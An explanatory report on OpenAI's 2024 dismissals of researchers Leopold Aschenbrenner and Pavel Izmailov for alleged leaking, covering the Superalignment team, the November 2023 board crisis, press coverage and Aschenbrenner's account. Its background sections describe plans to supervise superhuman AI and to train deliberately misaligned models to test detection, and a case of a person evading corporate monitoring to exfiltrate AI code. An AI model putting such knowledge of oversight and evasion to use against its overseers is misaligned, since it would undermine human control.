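# OpenAI's 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking

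## Who were the two researchers, and what was happening at OpenAI?

In April 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking company information, meaning sharing it with people not authorised to have it. Aschenbrenner says his alleged leak was a brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers. He also says he was dismissed rather than just reprimanded because he had earlier given board members a memo about OpenAI's weak security. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Izmailov has said almost nothing publicly, so the dispute is largely about Aschenbrenner, and about whether the leak was the real reason for his dismissal or a pretext.

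Much of the suspicion about the dismissals comes from their timing. Five months earlier, OpenAI's board had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. A month after the dismissals, OpenAI dissolved the safety team both men had worked on.

### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company beneath it. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The new company was "capped-profit", meaning that investors and employees could earn a return only up to a limit.

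The nonprofit's directors governed the whole organisation. OpenAI (2023) said in November of that year that most of them were independent and that the independent directors held no shares in the business. The directors' main duty was to the mission. Like an ordinary board, they could dismiss the chief executive, but they did not answer to shareholders for doing so. An employee who took a concern to them in 2023 was therefore raising it above his managers, within the organisation.

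According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that arrangement changed in October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation. This type of company must weigh its mission and the interests of others alongside profit. The Foundation still controls the business.

### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that developers steer current models with the help of people who rate the models' output. They argued that this method fails once a system is much smarter than its raters, because the raters can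 no longer tell good work from bad.

They planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it carry the work further. They would need ways to train such a system on tasks that people struggle to judge and to search it for bad behaviour. They also meant to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether their tests would catch them. They gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, and conceded that they might not succeed.

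OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, who said that its allocation never came near 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, so it could have meant an equal share each year or a little at first and a large amount in the fourth. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote under his own name, after resigning, that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem grew worse after the fight over Altman in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start.

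### The two men

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15, and graduated top of his class in 2021 with degrees in economics and in mathematics and statistics. In an interview published in early June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he then did economic research at Oxford and elsewhere before joining the Future Fund, a small grant-making foundation funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The foundation collapsed along with FTX in November 2022. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, in his early twenties, as one of the first members of the Superalignment team. He is the only contributor the July announcement names besides its two authors.

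Izmailov took a more usual path into machine learning. By his own account, he studied applied mathematics and computer science, began a doctorate at Cornell in 2017, moved to New York University and finished there in 2023. At OpenAI he worked on the Superalignment team under Jeff Wu, Leike and Sutskever, and later on reasoning, which meant getting language models to work through problems in steps. *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), a speaker's biography for a research workshop, lists a contribution to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and a new post at the rival developer Anthropic. He now also teaches at New York University.

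The two men had different jobs, though accounts often call both of them safety researchers. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, by Woo and Palazzolo, was the first report of the dismissals. It placed Aschenbrenner on the safety team and described Izmailov as a reasoning researcher who had also spent time on that team. The "ally of Sutskever" in the headline is Aschenbrenner.

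The two men and ten others wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), which the team released in December 2023. They tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. They had a small model label the training examples, trained a large model on those imperfect labels, and measured how far the large model's performance rose above the small model's, towards the level it reaches when trained on correct answers.

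On language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that favoured confident predictions. Results were much poorer on the data that OpenAI uses to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. The researchers presented the methods as proofs of concept and published their code.

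### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman. Its four remaining members were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The only reason OpenAI gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned.

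By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision to remove Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, apologised and signed as well.

Aschenbrenner did not sign. On those figures, 23 people had not signed by Monday night, though some may have done so later. He told Patel that there had been pressure to sign and that he agreed with part of the letter, because he thought the board had by then lost the staff's trust and should probably resign. He objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace the existing one. He also said that Leike was among the most senior people who did not sign.

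Within days the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board, and the other three directors who had voted Altman out left. Altman wrote to the staff that he bore Sutskever no ill will and hoped to find a way for him to continue at the company. Sutskever never came back to work there, according to Kahn.

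The record gives only limited support to the idea that the April 2024 dismissals were retaliation against Sutskever's side. Altman's message listed Leike, by first name, among the leaders ready to run the company, and Leike kept his post until he resigned in May. So if Aschenbrenner is right about who signed, not signing was not enough by itself to get someone fired. But Leike was far more senior and harder to dismiss quietly.

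Altman rejoined the board on 8 March 2024, about a month before the dismissals. The new directors had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the November events, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale found that Altman was removed because trust between him and the old board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security. That makes it harder to connect the removal with Aschenbrenner's security memo, even though he had given the memo to directors in the same year. However, the summary is brief and comes from a committee of the new board. The board also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors alongside the summary, but Aschenbrenner had already gone to directors himself by then.

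### The end of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Leike resigned within hours, Hetzner (2024) reported the next morning in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. That Friday, Leike explained his resignation, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other groups. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said that the company would put more weight on testing the models it was building than on theories about future ones.

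The two dismissals came in the middle of a longer run of departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, said he had lost trust in the leadership, and Kahn counted at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike who had left in recent months. Not all of them left for the same reason. Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

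### Why developers keep secrets, and why safety researchers talk

The two kinds of information that matter most to a company like OpenAI are model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer spends enormous sums on chips, electricity and staff to produce them, but anyone who copies the files that store them has the model. A thief could also remove the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models. A rival who learns one can save months of trial and error in training its own model.

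Model weights and research methods need different protection. Weights are large files on guarded machines, so a company can limit who opens them and watch for unusual transfers. But a researcher can reveal a method in a conversation or a few lines of a shared document, so an employer has to set rules for what its researchers say and write. Those rules will also restrict a good deal of talk that gives nothing important away. Aschenbrenner did not oppose secrecy, and his security memo argued that OpenAI was doing far too little to keep foreign states from stealing weights or methods.

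Safety research, however, gives companies reasons to share their work. A team that says it can control a very powerful system has to persuade outsiders with no stake in the company's success. In the July 2023 announcement, Leike and Sutskever wrote that solving the problem included convincing the wider machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. They also wrote that they planned to share their results broadly and considered helping with the safety of other companies' models part of their job. Researchers also need criticism before they publish, and in a young field many of the best critics work elsewhere. The field is small, and Aschenbrenner described meeting the same few people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same parties. He said OpenAI's researchers sent safety ideas to outsiders for comment all the time.

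A promise to share results is not permission to share every internal document. Plans for future security or a guess at when AGI will arrive can be both safety ideas and company information, and the July announcement included no rule for telling the two apart.

### Timeline, July 2023 to July 2024

Several of the dates below rely on Aschenbrenner's memory. He told Patel that he wrote the brainstorming document a couple of months after the team's launch, and that it was over six months old when OpenAI questioned him about it. Both statements fit a date around September 2023. He gave only the year for the security memo, so it may be older than the first dated entry. The exact day of the dismissals is not public, but Hemmadi (2024) relayed news of them on 12 April in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*.

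| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023, month unknown | Aschenbrenner writes the security memo. Some weeks later he gives it to board members and, he says, receives a formal warning from the human resources department. |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team. |
| About September 2023 | Aschenbrenner writes the brainstorming document, which he shares with three outside researchers. |
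| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman. |
| 20 November 2023 | Nearly all staff have signed the letter against the board. |
| 21 November 2023 | The board decides to rehire Altman. |
| 14 December 2023 | The team releases the weak-to-strong generalization paper. |
| 8 March 2024 | Altman regains his seat on the board. |
| Early April 2024 (approximate) | OpenAI dismisses Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. |
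| By 12 April 2024 | The press reports the dismissals. |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike announce that they are leaving. |
| Mid-May 2024 (approximate) | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team. |
| Early June 2024 | Aschenbrenner gives his account in public. |
| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times reports that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. |

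## What was reported in April 2024, and what is known about Izmailov?

Nearly everything the public learned about the dismissals in April 2024 came from one article by Woo and Palazzolo in The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. Other outlets relayed it over the following days. Aschenbrenner later gave his own account, which readers can check the article against, but there is still little other information about Izmailov's dismissal.

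### The original report

Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, citing one unnamed "person with knowledge of the situation". The reporters added that it was not clear what the two had leaked. The article's two opening paragraphs, readable without a subscription, do not include the date of the dismissals, the recipient of the information, or any comment from OpenAI or either man.

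Reporters use the phrase "a person with knowledge" for almost anyone in a position to know, so the source could have been an executive, a colleague or a friend of one of the men. The source may have seen the evidence behind the accusation or only heard that OpenAI had made it. The article is therefore reasonable evidence that OpenAI dismissed two people and gave leaking as the reason, but weak evidence that either of them leaked anything.

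Aschenbrenner has since confirmed that OpenAI fired him and accused him of leaking, which makes the source's claim about Izmailov more believable. But as far as is known, Izmailov has not publicly confirmed that he was fired, and his biographies show only that he used to work at OpenAI. The claim that he was dismissed, rather than simply leaving, seems to rest on this one source.

The reporters were also inconsistent about whether the leak was an allegation or a fact. They wrote "allegedly leaking" in their first sentence, but in the second paragraph they referred to the information the two men "leaked". Writers who summarised the article could copy either version.

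Woo and Palazzolo also described the dismissals as among the first staffing changes to become public since Altman regained his board seat in March. They did not write that Altman was removing his opponents, though the timing and the description of Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever could suggest it. They did not call Izmailov anyone's ally.

### How later coverage went further

The most serious addition was the claim that the information went to journalists. Gizmodo's *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov*, a short undated profile of the pair, says OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for "allegedly leaking information to journalists" and attributes this to The Information. It makes the same claim about Izmailov, about whom less is known, but without the word "allegedly".

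The free paragraphs of The Information's original article don't mention journalists. The subscriber-only part could, but this seems unlikely. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* both credit The Information with details that are missing from the free paragraphs, so both probably drew on more of the article. Neither mentions journalists. A leak to the press would have been the most striking detail in the story, so it is hard to see why both would have left it out.

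The recipient matters because a person who gives information to a reporter normally expects some of it to be published, while a researcher who sends a draft to a colleague elsewhere may only want comments. An employer can forbid both and call both leaking. Aschenbrenner says he shared a draft with outside researchers for comments. Nobody has said publicly who, if anyone, received information from Izmailov.

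Some of the additions are more credible. Silicon UK, citing The Information, reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and McKay relayed the same point in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers for Alleged Leaking*. The full article probably does mention an investigation. McKay also wrote that the two men "were asked to leave", although his previous sentence said OpenAI had dismissed them. The difference matters because a person who is asked to leave may be able to resign and negotiate terms. Aschenbrenner says he was fired, and the free part of the original article uses "fired" for both men.

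Other writers made the accusation sound worse. Silicon UK presented the leaks as fact in its headline, but kept "allegedly" in the first sentence of its story. On 13 April the Indian news site LatestLY reported that the men had lost their jobs for leaking "critical information". *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*, a news article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, connected the men with "company secrets going public" after months of leaks. In their opening paragraphs, Woo and Palazzolo had neither called the information critical nor written that it had become public.

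The Decoder speculated that the alleged leak might have concerned Q*, an OpenAI research project that had already been in the news and reportedly involved a model able to solve mathematical problems it had not seen before. Its writer reasoned that Q* was the only major recent leak from OpenAI and that the two men's work fitted it. McKay also mentioned Q*, after noting that there was no word on what the men had leaked.

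This guess deserves no weight. Many people at OpenAI worked on reasoning or safety, so someone's field can't identify them as the leaker. The article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted described months of leaks, which does not fit the idea that only one leak was important. The Decoder also described Q* as already in use in GPT-5, a model OpenAI had not released. None of the writers who mentioned Q* had a source connecting either man with it.

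The Decoder's headline called both men "AI safety researchers", which suggests a purge of safety staff more strongly than the facts do, because Izmailov had already moved to other work. The article also raised Aschenbrenner's ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI, as a possible motive for a leak, but said nobody knew whether those ties were relevant. It suggested no such motive for Izmailov.

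Some outlets covered the same material carefully. Hemmadi wrote on 12 April that OpenAI had "reportedly" dismissed the two, attributed this to The Information's source, and gave each man's job correctly. A month later, Fortune (2024) still described Aschenbrenner as "reportedly fired for leaking information". Its list of safety researchers who had left before Sutskever and Leike included Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, but not Izmailov.

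### Izmailov's research and career

Izmailov's work is much better documented than his departure from OpenAI. The table lists the main dates and the strength of the evidence for each.

| Period | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2017 | Student at Lomonosov Moscow State University, in a group working on Bayesian methods | Izmailov's own biography |
| 2017 to 2023 | Doctoral student at Cornell, then at New York University (NYU) under Andrew Gordon Wilson | The same biography |
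| 2019 to 2022 | Research internships at Amazon and Google | The same biography |
| June 2023 to May 2024 | Researcher at OpenAI | An unsourced profile on The Org; his own biographies confirm the job but not the months |
| By 12 April 2024 | Dismissal from OpenAI | One unnamed source |
| From 2024 or early 2025 | Researcher at Anthropic | His own biographies; only The Org has a starting month, May 2024 |
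| From autumn 2025 | Assistant professor at NYU, while remaining at Anthropic | His own and the university's pages |

Izmailov's profile on The Org, a website that collects company organisation charts, lists him at OpenAI until May 2024, although the press had reported his dismissal by 12 April. He may have stayed on the payroll for some weeks, or the profile may give the wrong month. The profile is too weak a source to cast doubt on the reported timing.

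Before joining OpenAI, Izmailov worked mainly on Bayesian deep learning. Ordinary training produces one set of weights for a neural network. A Bayesian method considers many sets that fit the data and combines their predictions, and where the predictions disagree, the user can see that the result is uncertain. A large network has too many possible sets of weights to examine, so researchers look for approximations that need less computation. Several of the talks he lists from 2018 to 2023 cover such approximations and how well they work. He shared an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, for work on using Bayesian methods to choose between models.

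Two of his other subjects, spurious correlations and knowledge distillation, are closer to his work at OpenAI. Spurious correlations are accidental patterns in training data that a network can learn, for example by recognising an animal from the background of the photograph. In knowledge distillation, a model learns to imitate another, usually larger, model. In the weak-to-strong experiments, a large model instead learned from a small one, and the results depended heavily on whether it copied the small model's mistakes.

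Izmailov presented the weak-to-strong work at the OpenAI Forum, the company's own event series, in January 2024 and at a Columbia University seminar in February. In March he sat on a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about generative AI in the physical sciences. He was therefore speaking publicly about OpenAI's safety research about two months before his dismissal. The talks give no sign of a dispute with the company, though a private dispute would not show up in a list of talks.

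The exact date of his move to reasoning is not public. NYU Tandon, the engineering school where he now teaches, credits him with helping to develop o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) and released later in 2024, after he had left. The claim that he contributed comes from him and his university, and it is plausible because his team was working on that kind of model while he was there.

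At Anthropic, Izmailov contributed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 and remained interested in alignment. In *CILVR Seminar*, the announcement of his December 2025 talk at NYU, he argued that training large reasoning models still needs new methods and said he would discuss weak-to-strong generalization as a matter of safety, security and capability (Izmailov, 2025). He told NYU Tandon that achieving AGI "is going to be harder than many people think". He accepted that an AGI with the wrong aims could be dangerous but did not expect a malicious machine in the near future.

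Izmailov seems to have arranged his move to NYU while still at OpenAI. On older versions of his website, he describes himself as a current OpenAI researcher who will join NYU in autumn 2025, and the latest talk listed is from March 2024. He may, however, have added the NYU post after his dismissal and left an outdated job description beside it.

### Has Izmailov or OpenAI explained his dismissal?

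Neither Izmailov nor OpenAI is known to have publicly explained his dismissal. When McKay wrote his article, neither researcher had answered requests for comment, and OpenAI had made no public comment. OpenAI also did not immediately respond to Hemmadi's publication, The Logic. When Aschenbrenner gave his account in June, attention shifted to his claims, and OpenAI's later replies were about him. OpenAI does not seem to have explained Izmailov's case even in general terms.

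Izmailov had an obvious opportunity to discuss his dismissal when the investor Matt Turck interviewed him in January 2026. The published chapter list for The MAD Podcast's *The Evaluators Are Being Evaluated* (2026) allots about two and a half minutes to his path from mathematics in Russia to the Superalignment team, and just over one minute to a comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and academia. Another chapter covers his move to NYU, which he made, according to the show notes, to pursue exploratory ideas that large developers often overlook. None of the chapter titles mentions a dismissal or a leak.

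Izmailov could have many reasons for his silence. He may be bound by a contract or may not want his name linked to the accusation again, and with two new posts he has little to gain from reopening the matter. Employers seldom discuss individual dismissals either, so neither side's silence should be treated as an admission.

### Why the two cases have to be kept apart

No reliable evidence shows that Izmailov was a critic of OpenAI, although accounts of the dismissals often treat him and Aschenbrenner as alike. No memo, complaint or open letter has surfaced in which he objected to the company's conduct before his dismissal. His membership of the Superalignment team is not a sign of dissent, because OpenAI set up the team.

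There is also no good reason to assume that the two men took part in the same leak. They had worked on the same team and written a paper together, and their dismissals became public at the same time, but one investigation can find two unrelated breaches, particularly if the company searches many employees' messages or files. Woo and Palazzolo's wording is consistent with a joint disclosure, two separate ones, or an accusation that was wrong about one or both men.

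Aschenbrenner's explanation for his own firing depends mostly on things he says happened to him, above all the HR warning over the security memo, so most of it does not bear on Izmailov's dismissal. The exception is his recollection, in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, that a lawyer asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. Izmailov had been on that team, but he had already moved to different work, and a question put to Aschenbrenner about the team's loyalty is poor evidence of why OpenAI dismissed Izmailov.

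The gap also makes Aschenbrenner's case harder to judge. If Izmailov had never criticised OpenAI and was fired for sharing a similar document, that would suggest the company punished leaks severely regardless of who was responsible. His dismissal would reveal little about whether Aschenbrenner's punishment was excessive if he had disclosed something far more sensitive. The comparison depends on what Izmailov was accused of disclosing, to whom, and whether he had received an earlier warning, none of which OpenAI has published.

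## What does Aschenbrenner say happened?

Aschenbrenner gave his account of the dismissal in his June 2024 interview with Patel. The interview lasted more than four hours, and about twelve minutes of it covered his departure. They seem to have recorded it in late May, because Patel described the resignations of Sutskever and Leike as the previous week's news. Aschenbrenner was recalling the dismissal about six weeks later, but some of the events he described had happened months before it.

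Patel introduced him as a friend, and Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that the two have shared an office. Aschenbrenner also had a series of essays on AGI to promote, which he released alongside the interview, and he announced an investment firm that would bet on AGI arriving before the end of the decade. According to Roytburg, the firm grew to $45 billion before losses cut it to about $10 billion in July 2026. A reputation as the man OpenAI punished for warning about security could help him attract readers and investors. Patel asked whether there was more to the dismissal than the leak and later suggested a possible defence of OpenAI, but nobody was there to give the company's side.

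### The security memo

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, and he says they mostly found it helpful.

The memo is not public, but Aschenbrenner made a similar argument elsewhere in the interview. He told Patel that stealing from AI developers was extremely easy. Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from zero to four, with four meaning resistance to state attackers. Aschenbrenner said the company put itself at zero. He also cited a recent indictment of a man accused of taking important AI code to China. The man got past the monitoring by copying the code into Apple's note-taking app and exporting it as a PDF. Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had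 the best security of any AI developer and that a startup's would be worse.

He thought the theft of weights would matter most once developers had built AGI, but he wanted them to start protecting weights at once because he expected good protection to take years to build. He thought people underestimated how much the theft of methods mattered. He estimated that better algorithms roughly triple what the same computing power can achieve each year. A two-year lead in secret methods would then be equivalent to having a computing cluster about ten times as large, and a three-year lead to having one about thirty times as large.

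As an example of successful secrecy, Aschenbrenner told Patel how the physicist Leo Szilard had pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear chain reaction, which left German scientists pursuing heavy water instead. Carelessness with technical secrets would be surprising from someone with these views, but he could still have been more relaxed than OpenAI's managers about disclosing the company's plans.

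Aschenbrenner says OpenAI suffered a "major security incident", which he did not describe, a few weeks after he circulated the memo. The transcript once linked to an item about an incident at this point, but according to a current footnote, it was not the one he meant. He says the incident prompted him to give the memo to a couple of board members, after he had already raised the problem with the leadership.

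He also says that managers generally responded to his concerns by telling him security was their top priority, but that they did not treat it as one when basic measures required serious money or trade-offs.

### The HR warning

Aschenbrenner says he learned within days that the leadership was very unhappy with him for giving the memo to the board. He added that the directors had "apparently" hassled the leadership about security, which suggests he heard this from others. The human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo.

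He says the HR person also told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive. That remark was about the memo's content, while the warning, as he describes it, was about whom he had given the memo to.

Patel suggested that someone defending OpenAI might say Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, though he also found it odd to treat the directors as outsiders when their job was to see that OpenAI followed its mission. The remark about racism is harder to defend, if HR made it as Aschenbrenner recalls, because foreign governments do try to steal valuable technology. *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's long commentary on the interview, called it absurd. But Aschenbrenner was paraphrasing a conversation with someone he did not name, and the wording of the memo's passages on China might explain part of the reaction. He conceded that he had probably not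 been at his most diplomatic.

He did not give the date of the HR warning or say whether it was in writing or threatened him with dismissal if he broke another rule.

### The lawyer's questions and the search

Shortly before dismissing him, OpenAI had Aschenbrenner speak to a lawyer, in a conversation that he says quickly turned adversarial. He recalled questions on these subjects:

- his views on AI progress and AGI
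- how much security AGI would need
- whether the government should be involved in AGI
- whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company
- what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues, he says, and came back to tell him that he was fired.

Most of these questions would not help a lawyer find out whether a particular document had left the company, though some could still have had a legitimate purpose. A lawyer looking into leaks might ask about the board crisis because confidential information had reached the press at the time, and questions about government could have concerned his conversations with outsiders. Aschenbrenner gave only the subjects, so the lawyer's exact wording is unknown. His list is also probably incomplete. OpenAI later accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received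 the brainstorming document, so someone must have asked him about that during the investigation.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the leak by going through all of his "digital artifacts" from his time there. The search seems to have led to the accusation. He does not explain what prompted OpenAI to search his files, or whether it did so before or after the lawyer questioned him.

If OpenAI was already investigating leaks and checked many people's files, it could have found Aschenbrenner's document by chance. The leak looks much more like a pretext if OpenAI first doubted his loyalty and then looked for an offence. thezvi assumed the latter and called the search a "fishing expedition". Transformer also wrote that, in Aschenbrenner's telling, OpenAI seemed to be looking for a reason to fire him. Aschenbrenner himself did not claim this in the interview. He offered the lawyer's questions as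 helpful context and left listeners to draw the conclusion.

### The brainstorming document

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking, and that he and others pressed the company to say what the alleged leak was. He told Patel that the company's full answer was that he had written a brainstorming document in 2023 about the preparedness, safety and security measures needed on the path to AGI, and had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He did not name the researchers.

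He says he checked the document for sensitive information before sharing it and removed a mention of a future computing cluster from the external copy. The document also linked to some internal slides, but the link did not work for people outside OpenAI and he did not send them the slides. At most, the recipients could have learned from the link that the slides existed.

When Aschenbrenner asked OpenAI which part was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the Superalignment team's four-year plan had already made that horizon public. He added that Altman said this sort of thing publicly all the time and that Leike, he thought, had recently mentioned it on a podcast.

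This reply covers the date but not the words about preparedness. If the line showed that OpenAI expected AGI within a few years but had set no deadlines for its safety measures, outsiders would have learned something from it that was not in the July announcement, and it could have embarrassed the company. But Aschenbrenner only summarised the line, and it may have been his own suggestion rather than a description of OpenAI's plans.

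His other defence is that researchers at OpenAI shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time. This defence could hold even if the document included something confidential, because it would suggest that OpenAI had punished him for something it tolerated in others. He did not claim that anyone had approved the document for sharing or that a written rule allowed it. His redactions show that he took some care, but also that he knew the document contained things he should not send out. He decided for himself what to remove, and OpenAI disagreed about at least one line.

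### The other grounds

Aschenbrenner says the leak was the main allegation and the one OpenAI told its staff about, but that the company "threw in" a couple of others. One was that he had not been forthcoming during the investigation. He says he did not remember at first who had received the brainstorming document, only that he had discussed its ideas with some outside researchers.

He answered that the document was more than six months old and had taken him a day, so he had not remembered it. He had shared it as a Google Doc from his OpenAI email account, and thezvi pointed out that OpenAI could easily look up who had received it. Someone trying to hide a leak would be unlikely to share it that way, and it is normal to forget who received a draft half a year earlier. But the strength of this ground for dismissal depends on what the investigators asked and how he answered, and only his short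 summary is public.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also objected to how he was "engaging on policy". It cited his conversations with a couple of outside researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. It also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says he had been discussing this view with many people in the field, and had thought OpenAI's norms allowed employees to talk to outsiders about the future of AGI in general terms.

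This is the weakest of the grounds as he describes them. A prediction about what governments will do is not company information, so sharing it is not a leak unless he revealed OpenAI's own plans too. A company may reasonably want to know who is speaking to policy experts in its name, but Aschenbrenner did not say whether he had claimed to speak for OpenAI.

The remaining ground was the HR warning over the security memo.

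### What does he say caused the dismissal?

Aschenbrenner says that the alleged leak was the brainstorming document, and that he was dismissed for it because of his earlier HR warning. He says OpenAI told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for it.

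A few minutes later, Patel spoke as though OpenAI had counted giving the memo to the board as part of the leak, and Aschenbrenner corrected him again. He said the leak allegation was only about the document he had shared for feedback, and that the memo was a separate issue.

If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI would only have warned him about the document had it not already warned him over the memo. The first warning alone did not get him fired, since he kept his job for some time afterwards and OpenAI dismissed him only when it had a new offence to accuse him of. Aschenbrenner was sometimes less precise, calling the memo "a major reason" for his firing and saying that OpenAI had told him he would not have been fired without it. Both statements are compatible with the more precise account, but neither mentions the document.

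OpenAI could accept much of this account and still argue that it followed ordinary practice, since employers often punish a second offence more severely than a first. That argument works only if the first warning was fair. If Aschenbrenner was entitled to take a security concern to the directors, then a harsher penalty based on that warning punished him for raising the concern, even if the leak was real. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure.

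### How did the press change his claim?

Several outlets simplified Aschenbrenner's claim. Transformer wrote in its headline that he "says he was fired for raising security concerns to board", and its opening said that, by his account, OpenAI had given him that reason. The article then explained that OpenAI had also accused him of sharing a sensitive document, and it described the episode with the board as a contributing factor.

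In the Futurism article *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, Al-Sibai first wrote that Aschenbrenner had lost his job because HR objected to his memo about Chinese espionage. Within a paragraph or two, she reported his statement that OpenAI had fired him for leaking. She did not explain how the two reasons were related or mention that he had given the memo to board members.

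Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* reported that OpenAI warned Aschenbrenner about the memo, "then" went through his files and fired him, without indicating that months passed between the warning and the firing. It also reported that he wrote the memo after the security incident. In the interview, he said he had written it a few weeks before the incident, which was his reason for taking the memo to the board.

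NDTV's *The former employee was questioned by a lawyer about his views* made the opposite simplification, opening by stating that sharing the brainstorming document had led to his firing. This opening included the leak allegation but omitted the warning that, by his account, determined the penalty.

More than a year later, a profile by Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, repeated the shorter version of Aschenbrenner's account. It said he had argued on the podcast that the memo was "the real reason" for his dismissal. He had declined to comment for the article. Goldman's wording suggests that the leak was only a cover story, a claim OpenAI could refute by proving that the leak was genuine. Such proof would not refute what he actually told Patel, which concerns the severity of the punishment.

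### His manner and his standing at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner accepted some responsibility for his bad relations with the leadership. He told Patel that he had "ruffled some feathers", had probably been annoying about security at times, and had raised it repeatedly without always being diplomatic. He also disagreed with the leadership on other matters. He had not signed the letter supporting Altman, had pressed the leadership to keep its public commitments, and had asked whether building AGI infrastructure with authoritarian governments was consistent with OpenAI's mission and the national interest.

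Some former colleagues remember him similarly. A current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was willing to anger senior people "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, had a better impression. He recalled that his proposal to mark ChatGPT's output so that people could identify it later was languishing until Aschenbrenner took responsibility for pushing it.

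Goldman also reported a claim by several researchers that Aschenbrenner had been careless with confidential information at a holiday party. They said he told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false", and Wang also denied it. Goldman wrote that the alleged remark was unrelated to the dismissal.

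In his defence, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had promoted him a few months before it fired him. He recalled Sutskever saying at the time that he was "amazing" and that the company was lucky to have him. The promotion probably came after the HR warning, though he gave no exact date for either. If so, the warning had not ruined his career at OpenAI, which is some evidence against the idea that the leadership had wanted him out since the memo. But the praise came from Sutskever, who had lost most of his influence by the time of the dismissal.

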